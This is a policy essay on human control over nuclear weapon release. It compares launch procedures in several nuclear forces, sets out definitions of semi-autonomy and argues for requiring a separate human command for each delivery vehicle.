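# Human Command over Each Nuclear Weapon Release, and Autonomy in Take-off, Landing and Navigation

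## What a semi-autonomous nuclear weapon system is

A semi-autonomous nuclear weapon system does some tasks by itself, such as flying, steering or tracking, while people choose the target and command the release of the weapon. A fully autonomous one could choose a target and attack it without a further human decision. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes mature automation in early warning, targeting, launch control, and the craft and missiles that carry the weapons, often with people keeping the decisions that come before launch. The practical dispute is about which further tasks a machine may take over, and it needs fairly exact terms because different writers use the same words for different things.

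### Platforms, vehicles, warheads and orders

The warhead is the part that explodes. A delivery vehicle (a bomb, missile or torpedo) carries one or more warheads to the target and does not come back. The launch platform is the aircraft, submarine, land vehicle or silo that the delivery vehicle leaves from. Aircraft, submarines and land vehicles can return with their weapons still aboard.

Horowitz and colleagues consider separately how automation might affect platforms and delivery vehicles. Their example of a platform is a long-endurance nuclear-armed drone, which a government might fly as a signal to an adversary or hold ready for a strike. Their example of a delivery vehicle is a torpedo that could counter enemy defences or select targets by itself. If the drone strays off course, its operators face a serious accident, but it still carries its weapon and they may be able to recover it,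 whereas if the torpedo strays, an attack is already under way.

"Uncrewed" means that no person is aboard, whether a remote operator or software steers. The term is informative only for platforms, since no missile has a crew.

Release is the act by which one delivery vehicle leaves its platform for its target. Two human acts normally come before it. The authorising order is the national leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which travels down the chain of command through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. The release command comes later and lets one particular weapon go. One authorising order can cover a great many weapons, so release commands can far outnumber orders. Each delivery vehicle counts as one release, however many warheads it carries. A rule of one command per release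 would therefore still let a single command send a missile with several warheads, each bound for a different place.

### Where semi-autonomy ends

Most discussions start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

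A weapon system is semi-autonomous if a human operator picks the target. The system itself can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen targets, time the shot, and home in on the target. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete set, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad.

These definitions have been stable. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, noted that the 2023 text kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but as of early December no revised text is public.

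The directive does not mention nuclear weapons, and a system can meet its definition of semi-autonomous without a human commanding each release. A crew could pick forty targets, assign them to forty missiles and let software decide when to launch. This arrangement is semi-autonomous on the plain wording because operators selected every target, yet no person would have commanded the release of any particular missile. The definition also allows operators to select target groups, so selecting a single flotilla could lead to the release of several weapons.

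The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, so the forty missiles would probably be exempt. US rules on nuclear surety (the official term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together) would apply separately. For nuclear weapons, "semi-autonomous" has to mean more than it does in the directive, because people must command the release as well as choose the target.

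Hruby and Miller (2021) use the term even more loosely in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risk. They call a system autonomous when people take no part in evaluating its data, and they also refer to semi-autonomous vehicles. The label could therefore cover a machine that someone steers remotely or assists, whatever role the machine plays in choosing targets. A reader who moves between the two texts can easily mistake a statement about remotely controlled aircraft for one about targeting.

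None of these definitions depends on how sophisticated the software is. Hruby and Miller distinguish rules-based systems, such as an aircraft autopilot, in which people write "if this, then that" instructions, from machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from data. Rules-based systems fail in conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, and learning systems fail in situations unlike their training data. When Horowitz and colleagues write about autonomous systems in nuclear forces, they generally mean the rules-based kind. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to hold back from using it. The White House memorandum, by contrast, orders faster adoption of AI for national security in general, although its public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

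### Why a ballistic missile is not fully autonomous

Nobody steers an intercontinental ballistic missile in flight, but people choose its target before launch. Planners turn the target's location into guidance data for the missile's computer. After launch, the rocket motors burn for a few minutes. Onboard instruments measure every change in speed and direction, and the computer corrects the steering until the missile has the velocity that will carry its warhead to the target. The motors then stop and the warhead coasts, mostly above the atmosphere, until it falls on the target about half an hour after launch.

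The computer only works out how to reach a place that people have already picked. It does not search for targets and cannot choose between them, so the warhead will arrive at a base even if the enemy has since emptied it. For this reason, Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats guidance to predetermined coordinates as semi-autonomous.

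The same analysis contrasts the intercontinental missile with the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. The Harpy is far smaller and simpler, but it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody picks the particular radar that it hits. The classification does not depend on range, speed or destructive power.

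A weapon can fall short of full autonomy even if nobody can intervene after its release. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, but it is not fully autonomous because a human has already chosen its target. All the human judgment in a missile attack therefore has to happen before release, and the release command is the last point at which a person can refuse.

It is harder to tell whether an operator selected the target of an attack when the target moves. Just Security describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected. A nuclear weapon that searched for a mobile missile launcher or a submarine would raise the same problem, while one aimed at fixed coordinates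 would not.

### Critical functions and platform functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, supplied the other idea that the debate relies on. It defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Autonomy in other tasks does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

The remaining tasks include the platform functions, which are take-off, landing, navigation and anything else that moves or runs the platform. A bomber could take off, cross an ocean and land by itself without having autonomy in a critical function, so long as people aboard or on the ground chose the target and commanded the release. The same is true under the Pentagon's definitions, which are also based on targeting. Both approaches sort tasks by kind, and neither shows that the permitted tasks are safe.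 One worry is lost-link behaviour, the navigation setting that determines what an uncrewed platform does when it loses contact with its operators. The stakes are very high when that platform is an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role while the machine operates. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's positive input before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds under the supervision of a person who can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it runs without human input or supervision. Just Security matches the first roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

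In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems differ most clearly when the operator does nothing, whether because of confusion, death or jamming. An in-the-loop system then releases no weapon, while an on-the-loop system goes ahead with the release. This matters a great deal for positive control, the assurance that nuclear weapons are used when properly ordered and never otherwise. An on-the-loop system will release a weapon without a proper order if the supervisor cannot respond to a false alarm in time. An in-the-loop system can fail to carry out a valid order if nobody is left to act on it.

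These terms are more useful when applied to single functions than to whole systems. The same aircraft could have its crew out of the loop for navigation, on the loop for landing and in the loop for release. Saying that a weapon "has a human in the loop" is therefore nearly meaningless without specifying the function. It also leaves open how much the person contributes, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

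US policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and never used the phrase. The 2023 text does not use it either, and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American doctrine may be drifting further from the phrase. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV ran in June 2026 as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April that anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical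 operational decisions. The reported passages concern targeting in general and do not mention nuclear release.

A machine's place on this scale can also depend on how people choose to use it rather than on its engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts a person back in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on whether its users let it act alone. This is a concern for nuclear systems because if only a procedure or a software setting keeps one semi-autonomous, a later government could change that quickly, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

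### The two claims

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state two claims about nuclear weapons that people can accept or reject separately:

- Each release needs its own human command, which a person gives after the authorising order and which lets one delivery vehicle go.
- Autonomy in platform functions may be tolerable, provided that people keep the critical functions and the release command.

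The requirement that a human command each nuclear weapon release is a firm rule, while autonomy in take-off, landing and navigation is only tentatively permitted. A submarine steered entirely by its crew would still break the rule if one command launched all its missiles. An uncrewed bomber could comply if a person on the ground had to command the release of each bomb. Someone might accept the rule and still want a crew aboard every nuclear-armed aircraft, because they believe a machine carrying such weapons should always be under human control.

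Both claims are relevant to hardware that governments are building now. The US Air Force's new B-21 bomber is designed to allow flight without a crew, and Russia has developed a torpedo, Poseidon, and a cruise missile, Burevestnik, that are meant to carry nuclear warheads over very long distances with no one guiding them. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike to be the most tempted to automate, because they have the most to gain from it and may accept more risk. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

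Hruby and Miller recommend a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. Such a ban would still allow semi-autonomous systems, including the forty missiles for which people chose the targets but not the moment of launch.

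## How a nuclear release is ordered today, and how many human acts it takes

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) requires an explicit presidential order for nuclear use "at any level", so no general may fire even one small weapon on personal authority. Presidents normally choose an attack option, which may involve a handful of weapons or hundreds, rather than ordering single weapons. Officers further down the chain then carry out the releases. The number of human acts this takes varies greatly between silos, submarines and aircraft.

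### From the president to the crew

People settle most questions about particular weapons long before a crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the planning from presidential guidance through the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations. Planners pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check these choices against the laws of war.

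Planners assign weapons to targets before a president looks at a prepared option. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, they compare each weapon's yield and accuracy with the target's size and vulnerability. They may use one weapon against several targets, or send weapons from different kinds of platform at one well-protected target in case some fail to arrive. Under Air Force doctrine, Strategic Command plans down to the individual sortie, a single flight by one aircraft.

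The options are in a book that a military aide carries near the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the early version was too dense, and planners shortened it to what a later aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who dislikes all the options can ask for a new one. People with experience of the process told Knight-Boyle that planners can build an option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but that a crisis would leave no time to design a strike with hundreds.

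If warning sensors detect an attack, the US president joins a conference with senior military and civilian advisers. The advisers can argue, but the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sources disagree about whether the order passes through the Secretary of Defense. In *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found officials on both sides and concluded that neither the secretary nor the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can veto the order.

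To give the order, the president first uses a code from a card to prove their identity to a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon. This code unlocks nothing, so the popular phrase "nuclear codes" is misleading. Staff at the centre then write the emergency action message, a short encrypted order to the crews. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, and the codes that crews need to check the order and unlock their weapons. Knight-Boyle writes that the centre could send it within about a minute of the president's order and that crews would have it seconds later. If an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, officers aboard relay aircraft can send it instead.

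The authorising order is short because it refers to a plan, which contains the long list of weapons and targets. If missiles were on the way, the president might have less than ten minutes to choose. Nobody could review hundreds of pairs of weapons and targets in that time, so a separate command for each weapon would have to come from someone further down the chain of command.

### Missiles in silos

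The best public information is on the Minuteman III, the US intercontinental missile based in silos across the northern and central plains. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each, who work underground several miles from the silos. Each crew's launch centre controls and monitors its own group of 10 missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a US science advocacy group.

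When a message arrives, each crew checks that it is genuine, enters the plan into the launch computer and unlocks the missiles. At the set time, the crew's two officers turn their keys together. This counts as one vote to launch, and the missiles need votes from two crews, so four officers have to act. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an officer says in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from one of the three Air Force bases that run the missile fields.

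Those four officers can launch all 50 missiles in their squadron, more than twelve each. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that one properly conducted key turn sends a vote to "any number" of the squadron's missiles, so two votes are enough to launch them all. The United States has nine such squadrons with about 400 missiles in total, and on these figures 36 officers could launch every one. Unlike in the earlier example, where software decides when to fire forty missiles, people still choose the moment of launch, but they choose it for many missiles at once.

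Because a launch needs only two crews' votes, six of a squadron's ten officers could refuse without stopping it, as Knight-Boyle points out. The system is deliberately designed this way. Wiese's article describes how several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and the two-vote requirement also stops one crew from launching on its own.

Launching missiles in batches is an old practice. With the earlier Minuteman II, one crew's key turns launched ten missiles once another launch centre or an airborne command post had agreed, according to *Launching Missiles* by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. The National Park Service, which now runs one of the old launch centres as a museum, says the crew's whole part took under five minutes.

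In some situations fewer people may be enough. Officers on an airborne command post can launch the silo missiles if the underground crews cannot. Lewis and Tertrais cite Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, for the claim that one crew of two can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances. This appears to conflict with the officer's flat denial in Wiese's article, but both could be right if that officer meant normal operations. In either case, the number of people per missile is very small.

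### Submarines

On a US missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, check the order together and take the launch key from a safe that neither can open alone. Lewis and Tertrais count four people in the launch itself: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine missiles take about 15 minutes to be ready for launch after the order, while silo missiles can launch in as little as two minutes.

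In *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, Sagalyn (2015) describes watching a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania that simulated three launches. The weapons officer held a trigger that looked like a black joystick. Sagalyn does not say whether the officer squeezed it once for each missile, which is the most important detail for counting human acts. If each squeeze launches one missile, the crew already gives a separate release command for every weapon. If one squeeze starts a series, a few people could release up to 24 missiles, the most the submarine could carry at the time, with hardly more human acts than a silo squadron needs.

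Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Lewis and Tertrais describe a chain of command in which people check the launch order in pairs. The prime minister gives the order with the help of two authentication officials, one military and one civilian. Two officers at the naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, check it, and two people check it again at each later stage. On board, the executive officer and the weapons systems officer authenticate the message, and then the captain and the executive officer take the codes and the firing trigger from a safe, so at least three officers act on the submarine. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that its submarines do not need the coded locks that other countries fit to their weapons, because so many people have to act together. In 2010 the government limited each submarine to eight missiles and 40 warheads, though it has since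 stopped publishing such figures.

Each prime minister also writes a letter to each of the four submarine commanders, in case an attack destroys the government. The options officials have offered past prime ministers include leaving the choice to the captain. A captain given that choice would in effect make the national decision and then carry it out, so the authorising order and the release command would come from the same small group of people.

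### Bombers

Bomber crews can take off during a crisis, before the president has decided whether to order a strike, and fly home if no order comes. Air Force doctrine lets commanders depart from a safety rule in an emergency, but they may not expend a nuclear weapon until they have an authentic order. Because the crew travels with the weapons, it can give the release command hours after take-off.

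The doctrine does not specify how many acts a crew performs for each weapon. The B-2 has a crew of two and can carry up to 16 nuclear bombs, while the B-52 has a crew of five and can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A B-2 crew probably gives close to one command per weapon, because bombs meant for separate targets have to be dropped at separate moments. This is less certain for cruise missiles. They fly long distances by themselves, so a B-52 crew could release its whole load from one area, and a single act might release several missiles.

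France is the clearest case. Lewis and Tertrais report that on its nuclear-armed aircraft, both the pilot and the navigation officer must act. Each Rafale carries one nuclear missile, so the two always command the release of exactly one weapon.

### Russia and China

According to accounts that Lewis and Tertrais collected, Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff jointly prepare the permission to use nuclear weapons. The General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the units, where two officers must act at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* leaves open whether all three leaders must agree, but describes a system that should prevent any single person from issuing the launch command. Russia also has a reserve system, Perimeter, to send launch orders if an attack has cut off the leadership.

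In China, the authority to order a nuclear release lies with the Central Military Commission, or perhaps with its chair, Xi Jinping, alone. Several steps in a launch need two officers to act together, and the launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais wrote that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, possibly with a separate chain of command for each. Under that arrangement somebody has to fit a warhead to every missile, but this work prepares for a release and doesn't replace the command. The separation probably no longer covers the whole force, because China has since built some 300 new silos and a submarine on a nuclear patrol has to carry its missiles with the warheads already fitted.

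Public accounts of Russia and China leave out how many missiles a crew can launch with one act. Many of their missiles are on trucks that carry one each. It would be easy to require a separate command for each of these missiles, but a command post might also be able to launch missiles from several trucks together.

### What instruction 526-01 measures

US Strategic Command assigns a number to the human part of the process. Its instruction 526-01, from June 2020, sets out how the armed services are to test nuclear weapon systems and report the results. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law, and its director published *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

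The reliability of command and control procedures is the probability that a genuine order reaches the crews and that they then take every step needed to release a weapon. It covers everything from sending the message to releasing the weapon, including decoding the order, checking it and unlocking the weapon. The services estimate the probability that the message arrives and the probability that crews then complete every step within the time limit. Where feasible, test flights begin with an exercise message so that the test includes the crew's part. The Air Force also takes silo crews through a simulated launch twice a year, including the key turns.

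Strategic Command uses the resulting crew figure only to identify deficiencies and trends, and leaves it out of its main calculation. In that calculation, planners estimate the damage to a target by multiplying the probability that the weapon arrives by the probability that it then does enough damage. The probability of arrival depends on whether the weapon survives until launch, works properly and gets through the enemy's defences. The calculation assumes that a crew received the order and carried it out.

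Hayes shows why this matters with made-up numbers. If a missile works 90% of the time, and crews receive the order and act on it 85% of the time, the chance of both is 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85). Hayes argues that official estimates may make a president too confident that a strike would go as planned. The real values are secret, so it is hard to judge the size of any such error. The services also choose their own statistical methods, so even the secret figures for silos and submarines may not be comparable. Strategic Command may also have revised the instruction since 2020.

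The figure is probably weak evidence of whether crews would refuse an order. Refusing a valid order and misreading it would both count as failures, but crews in an exercise presumably know that nobody will die, so they have little reason to refuse. The measure also covers only valid orders, so it does not show how often a crew would act on a false one. It counts each extra human act as another place where a launch can fail, but does not count the mistakes that the act might catch.

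### How far practice already follows the rule

The published figures suggest that some forces already work with one command per weapon, while the US silo force is nowhere near it.

| Force | People who act after the order arrives | Weapons they can release | Separate command for each weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US silo missiles | 4 officers in two crews | Up to 50 missiles | No |
| US submarine | 4 | Up to 24 missiles (2015) | Unclear |
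| British submarine | At least 3 | Up to 8 missiles (2010) | Unclear |
| US bomber | Some or all of a crew of 2 (B-2) or 5 (B-52) | Up to 16 bombs or 20 cruise missiles | Probably for bombs, unclear for cruise missiles |
| French aircraft | 2 | 1 missile | Yes |

US law demands no more human action than present practice involves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a policy statement in the defence act for 2025, which says that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Four officers turning keys to launch fifty missiles satisfy that wording, because turning a key is a positive human action.

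A rule of one command per weapon would change little for aircraft and perhaps little for submarines, but it would change the silo force a lot. If the Air Force kept its two-vote system and had crews vote on each missile separately, a squadron would need 100 votes instead of two. Five crews would each cast 20 votes, and if a vote took 15 seconds (a guess), the whole squadron would need about five minutes. If only two crews survived, it would need more than twelve. Missiles from Russia take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. If the president wanted to launch before they landed, the extra minutes could mean that part of the squadron was destroyed before it launched, though the delay would hardly matter in a slower war.

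Separate commands would also change what happens when an act fails. Suppose each act succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent. If a single act covers 50 missiles, there is a 99% chance that all of them launch and a 1% chance that none does. With a separate act for each missile, the average number launched is still 49.5, but the chance that all 50 launch drops to about 60%. This would make almost no difference to a planner who needs most of the missiles, but would greatly hurt one who needs all 50. It would be odd to rely on a plan that needs every missile, though, because the missiles themselves sometimes fail.

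The rule counts missiles rather than warheads, so at the British ceiling of 2010, eight separate commands would have sent 40 warheads. The United States finished cutting its silo missiles to one warhead each in 2014, but it may not stay at that number. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* reports that a commission set up by Congress recommended planning for several warheads on the Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman. If each missile carried three warheads, four officers could launch 150 warheads from one squadron under today's procedure, whereas the rule would require 50 commands, one for each missile.

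## Why each weapon should need its own command

Writers on nuclear weapons often demand human control without saying how many times a person should have to act. Lin (2025) proposes five principles for governments that want to bring AI into their nuclear forces. The first is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. Today's US silo procedure would satisfy that principle, but a rule of one command per weapon is stricter and so needs separate justification.

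The best-known case for human control is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer reported with its highest confidence that the United States had launched missiles. Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, recounts why Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring the system, doubted the report. The computer showed only a handful of missiles, and a surprise attack would more likely have been overwhelming. Radar had not confirmed the launch, and Petrov did not trust the new detection system. He correctly treated the report as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Kallenborn argues that a machine programmed to respond at a high enough level of confidence would have started a nuclear war.

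Petrov's example supports having a person decide before any launch. It does not show whether one decision should cover all the weapons or each weapon should need its own, because Petrov was judging the alarm as a whole. If he had believed it and Soviet leaders had ordered a strike, the missile crews would have known less than he did. An argument for the per-weapon rule has to show that later human acts still help after an earlier one has gone wrong.

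### A release cannot be undone

Almost every step before a release can be reversed. Crews can stand down from alert, bombers can fly home, and a leader can cancel an order that nobody has carried out yet. These options end when the weapon leaves its platform.

The moment of release is decisive for nuclear missiles on operational duty, however far away the person releasing them is, because they cannot be aborted in flight. This is partly because an enemy who broke into an abort link could destroy them. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control of weapons in general, argues that it hardly seems meaningful for a person to release a weapon from 4,000 miles away. It suggests that meaningful control might require someone to monitor the weapon until impact, with the ability to abort, as some conventional weapons allow.

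Irreversibility supports a separate command for each weapon because weapons become irretrievable one at a time. After three of ten missiles have left, people still fully control the other seven. If one command covers all ten, they give up control of all ten at once, even if the last missile could have waited an hour with no disadvantage. Irreversibility by itself would justify only great care before the first release, and one careful decision covering all ten might provide that.

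### How much one error can set off

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes requiring a person to authorise each attack as a "natural fail-safe". The person may not prevent the first failure, but can stop the weapon system before it does more damage. Scharre defines "damage potential" as the harm a malfunctioning system could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the system fires, how many weapons it carries and how far it can reach. He is writing about autonomous weapons in general, but the same factors apply to a nuclear bomber. If a single command releases all 16 bombs on a B-2, the damage potential of one mistaken command is the harm all 16 could do.

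A made-up example shows how much separate commands would help. Suppose there are ten weapons and each command has a 0.001 chance of being given by mistake. If one command covers all ten weapons, the chance that all ten are released by mistake is 0.001. If each weapon needs its own command and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is released by mistake is about 0.01 (1 − 0.999^10), but the chance that all ten are is 0.001^10, or 10^-30. The expected number of weapons released by mistake is 0.01 either way.

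| Procedure | Chance that at least one goes | Chance that all ten go | Expected number released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command for all ten | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Ten commands, independent errors | About 0.01 | 10^-30 | 0.01 |
| Ten commands, 90% of error probability shared | About 0.0019 | About 0.0009 | 0.01 |

Independent commands thus replace a rare large accident with small accidents that are ten times as common. This may or may not be an improvement, depending on how the harm grows with the number of weapons. If every weapon does the same harm, the average harm is unchanged. If any nuclear explosion on another state's territory would set off a general war, most of the harm comes from the first weapon, and independent commands make things worse. If a government could explain away one stray weapon but not ten, independent commands are a large improvement.

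Petrov's reasoning gives some support to this last possibility, since he took the small number of missiles as a sign of error. But those missiles did not exist, and a government that had just lost a city to a real warhead would probably be much less willing to believe it was an accident.

The figure of 10^-30 is also far too low as an estimate of real risk. It assumes that ten people make unrelated mistakes at the same time, but in practice they would all be acting on the same order, which might rest on a false warning. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *As Tech Develops, So Must Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* cites a book by former US Defense Secretary William Perry and Tom Collina, who count at least five occasions since the Cuban missile crisis when the world came within minutes of accidental nuclear war. Each time, a human or machine error had made one side believe it was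 under attack. Such an error could mislead the leader and every launch crew at once.

Software can introduce shared errors too. Scharre points out that a flaw in one system probably exists in every identical system. He describes eight F-22 fighters that suffered total computer failures when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Each aircraft had its own computers and pilot, but the same fault affected all eight. Faults in early warning are especially hard to test for because real failures are rare. Hruby and Miller note that developers would have to simulate data for such failures, and a simulation can easily leave out the failure that eventually happens.

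Suppose, then, that 90% of the error probability comes from a shared cause such as one false warning. There is a 0.0009 chance that everyone believes the warning and all ten weapons are released, which is almost as bad as with a single command. The remaining 0.0001 per command is independent and adds practically nothing to that chance. The 90% is also invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If only 1% of the error probability were shared, the chance that all ten are released would still be 0.00001, far more than 10^-30.

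For nuclear weapons the shared part is probably large. Locks and codes already make it hard for one crew to release a weapon without an order, so most of the remaining errors are those that produce a mistaken order or a false belief that an order has arrived. On these numbers, requiring more commands gives very little protection against a mistaken mass launch if everyone acts on the same information at the same time.

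### Stopping between weapons

Separate commands do much better if people can discover the error partway through. Suppose a mistaken attack has begun and the first weapon has gone. Before each further release, there is a probability d that somebody catches the error and stops the rest. With N weapons in the plan, the expected number released is

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)^2 + … + (1 − d)^(N−1) = (1 − (1 − d)^N) / d.

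For ten weapons, this gives 10 if d is 0, about 6.5 if d is 0.1, and about 2 if d is 0.5. The chance that all ten are released falls even faster, to 39% when d is 0.1 and about 0.2% when d is 0.5. These large improvements apply to errors from a shared cause, where independent commands failed.

The value of d depends heavily on the time between releases. If the report exposing the error could arrive at any moment, after an average wait of ten minutes, and crews stop as soon as they get it, then with 15 seconds between releases d is about 0.025 and crews release about nine of the ten weapons on average. With two minutes between releases, d is about 0.18 and they release fewer than five on average. With ten minutes, d is about 0.63 and they release fewer than two.

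Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats every check as a fresh chance to notice the error. A crew that has accepted a false warning will probably accept it again if it rereads the same message a minute later. If no correcting news ever arrives in half of all mistaken attacks, and d is 0.5 in the other half, the average number released is about six rather than two. Crews are also fallible. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop.

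The benefit of giving each weapon its own command comes from fresh information and a real chance to stop before each release. The number of button presses matters very little. An officer who presses ten buttons in a row in response to one message has made only one decision.

A large strike by forces on alert leaves little time for such a chance. Blair (2020) estimates in *Loose Cannons* that US forces could execute a preplanned option in a few minutes. A false alarm might be discovered in that time, as Petrov's was, but the news would still have to reach the crews before they finished.

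A limited nuclear war could be much slower. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a study done at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, describes the series of choices that governments might face as a regional war escalated: whether to use a few weapons first, how to answer a limited attack, whether to expand their own attacks, and whether to go to all-out war. Between these decisions, leaders could learn what the first explosions had done, and the enemy might offer to talk. If the first command did not release every weapon, an offer that arrived half an hour after the first release could still save the remaining targets.

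Leaders could get some of this benefit without the rule by issuing a new authorising order for each step. The rule matters when one order covers an attack lasting hours, such as a series of bomber flights. Cancelling that order halfway through helps only if weapons are still waiting for a command and their crews can receive the message. CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) quotes a 2022 US commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". A president can terminate an attack only by stopping weapons that have not yet been released.

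### A person who judged the attack lawful

The laws of war provide a different kind of reason, one that would apply even if nobody had made an error about the warning. Three of their requirements concern individual attacks:

- Distinction means that forces may attack only military objectives and may never make civilians the object of attack.
- Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
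- Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to reduce civilian harm, including cancelling an attack when necessary.

The US military accepts that these principles cover its nuclear weapons, although it rejects the view that nuclear weapons are illegal in themselves. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, summarises ten documents that the command released under freedom of information law. According to a memorandum from the late 1990s, legal advisers must review all operational plans and preplanned targets, with no exception for nuclear weapons. A 2018 briefing tells staff to assess the risk to civilians, adjust the timing and choice of weapon, and cancel attacks as needed.

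These judgments depend on facts that can change. The usual definition of a military objective requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A headquarters may have moved since planners chose it as a target, or refugees may have filled the town beside an airfield. A lawyer who approved the target a year earlier could not have known this. A separate release command would let someone recheck each target shortly before the attack and hold back one weapon without abandoning the rest.

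A separate command for each weapon would also make clear who was responsible for each attack. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations on weapons that select their own targets, Human Rights Watch saw an accountability gap, because it is legally difficult and arguably unfair to hold operators criminally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does if they could not predict or control it. The group also argued that machines lack the human judgment needed to weigh proportionality case by case as situations change. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates does not select its own target, so the release command would add only a later judgment by someone with newer information than the planners had.

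Under present US guidance, the person at the end of the chain of command has to exercise fairly little legal judgment. According to the 2018 briefing, personnel must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. Subordinates ordinarily have no duty to second-guess their superiors on proportionality. A silo crew is very unlikely to have specific knowledge that an order is unlawful, because it cannot see the target and has no independent intelligence about it.

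The command's lawyers treat legal compliance as a way to secure obedience. The 2018 briefing repeats an observation from 1995 that following the laws of war helps ensure that personnel would obey an order to use nuclear weapons. On this view, lawyers settle the legal questions in advance so that crews will not hesitate. This is reasonable if the earlier review was sound and still applies, but it leaves the crew with almost no legal role.

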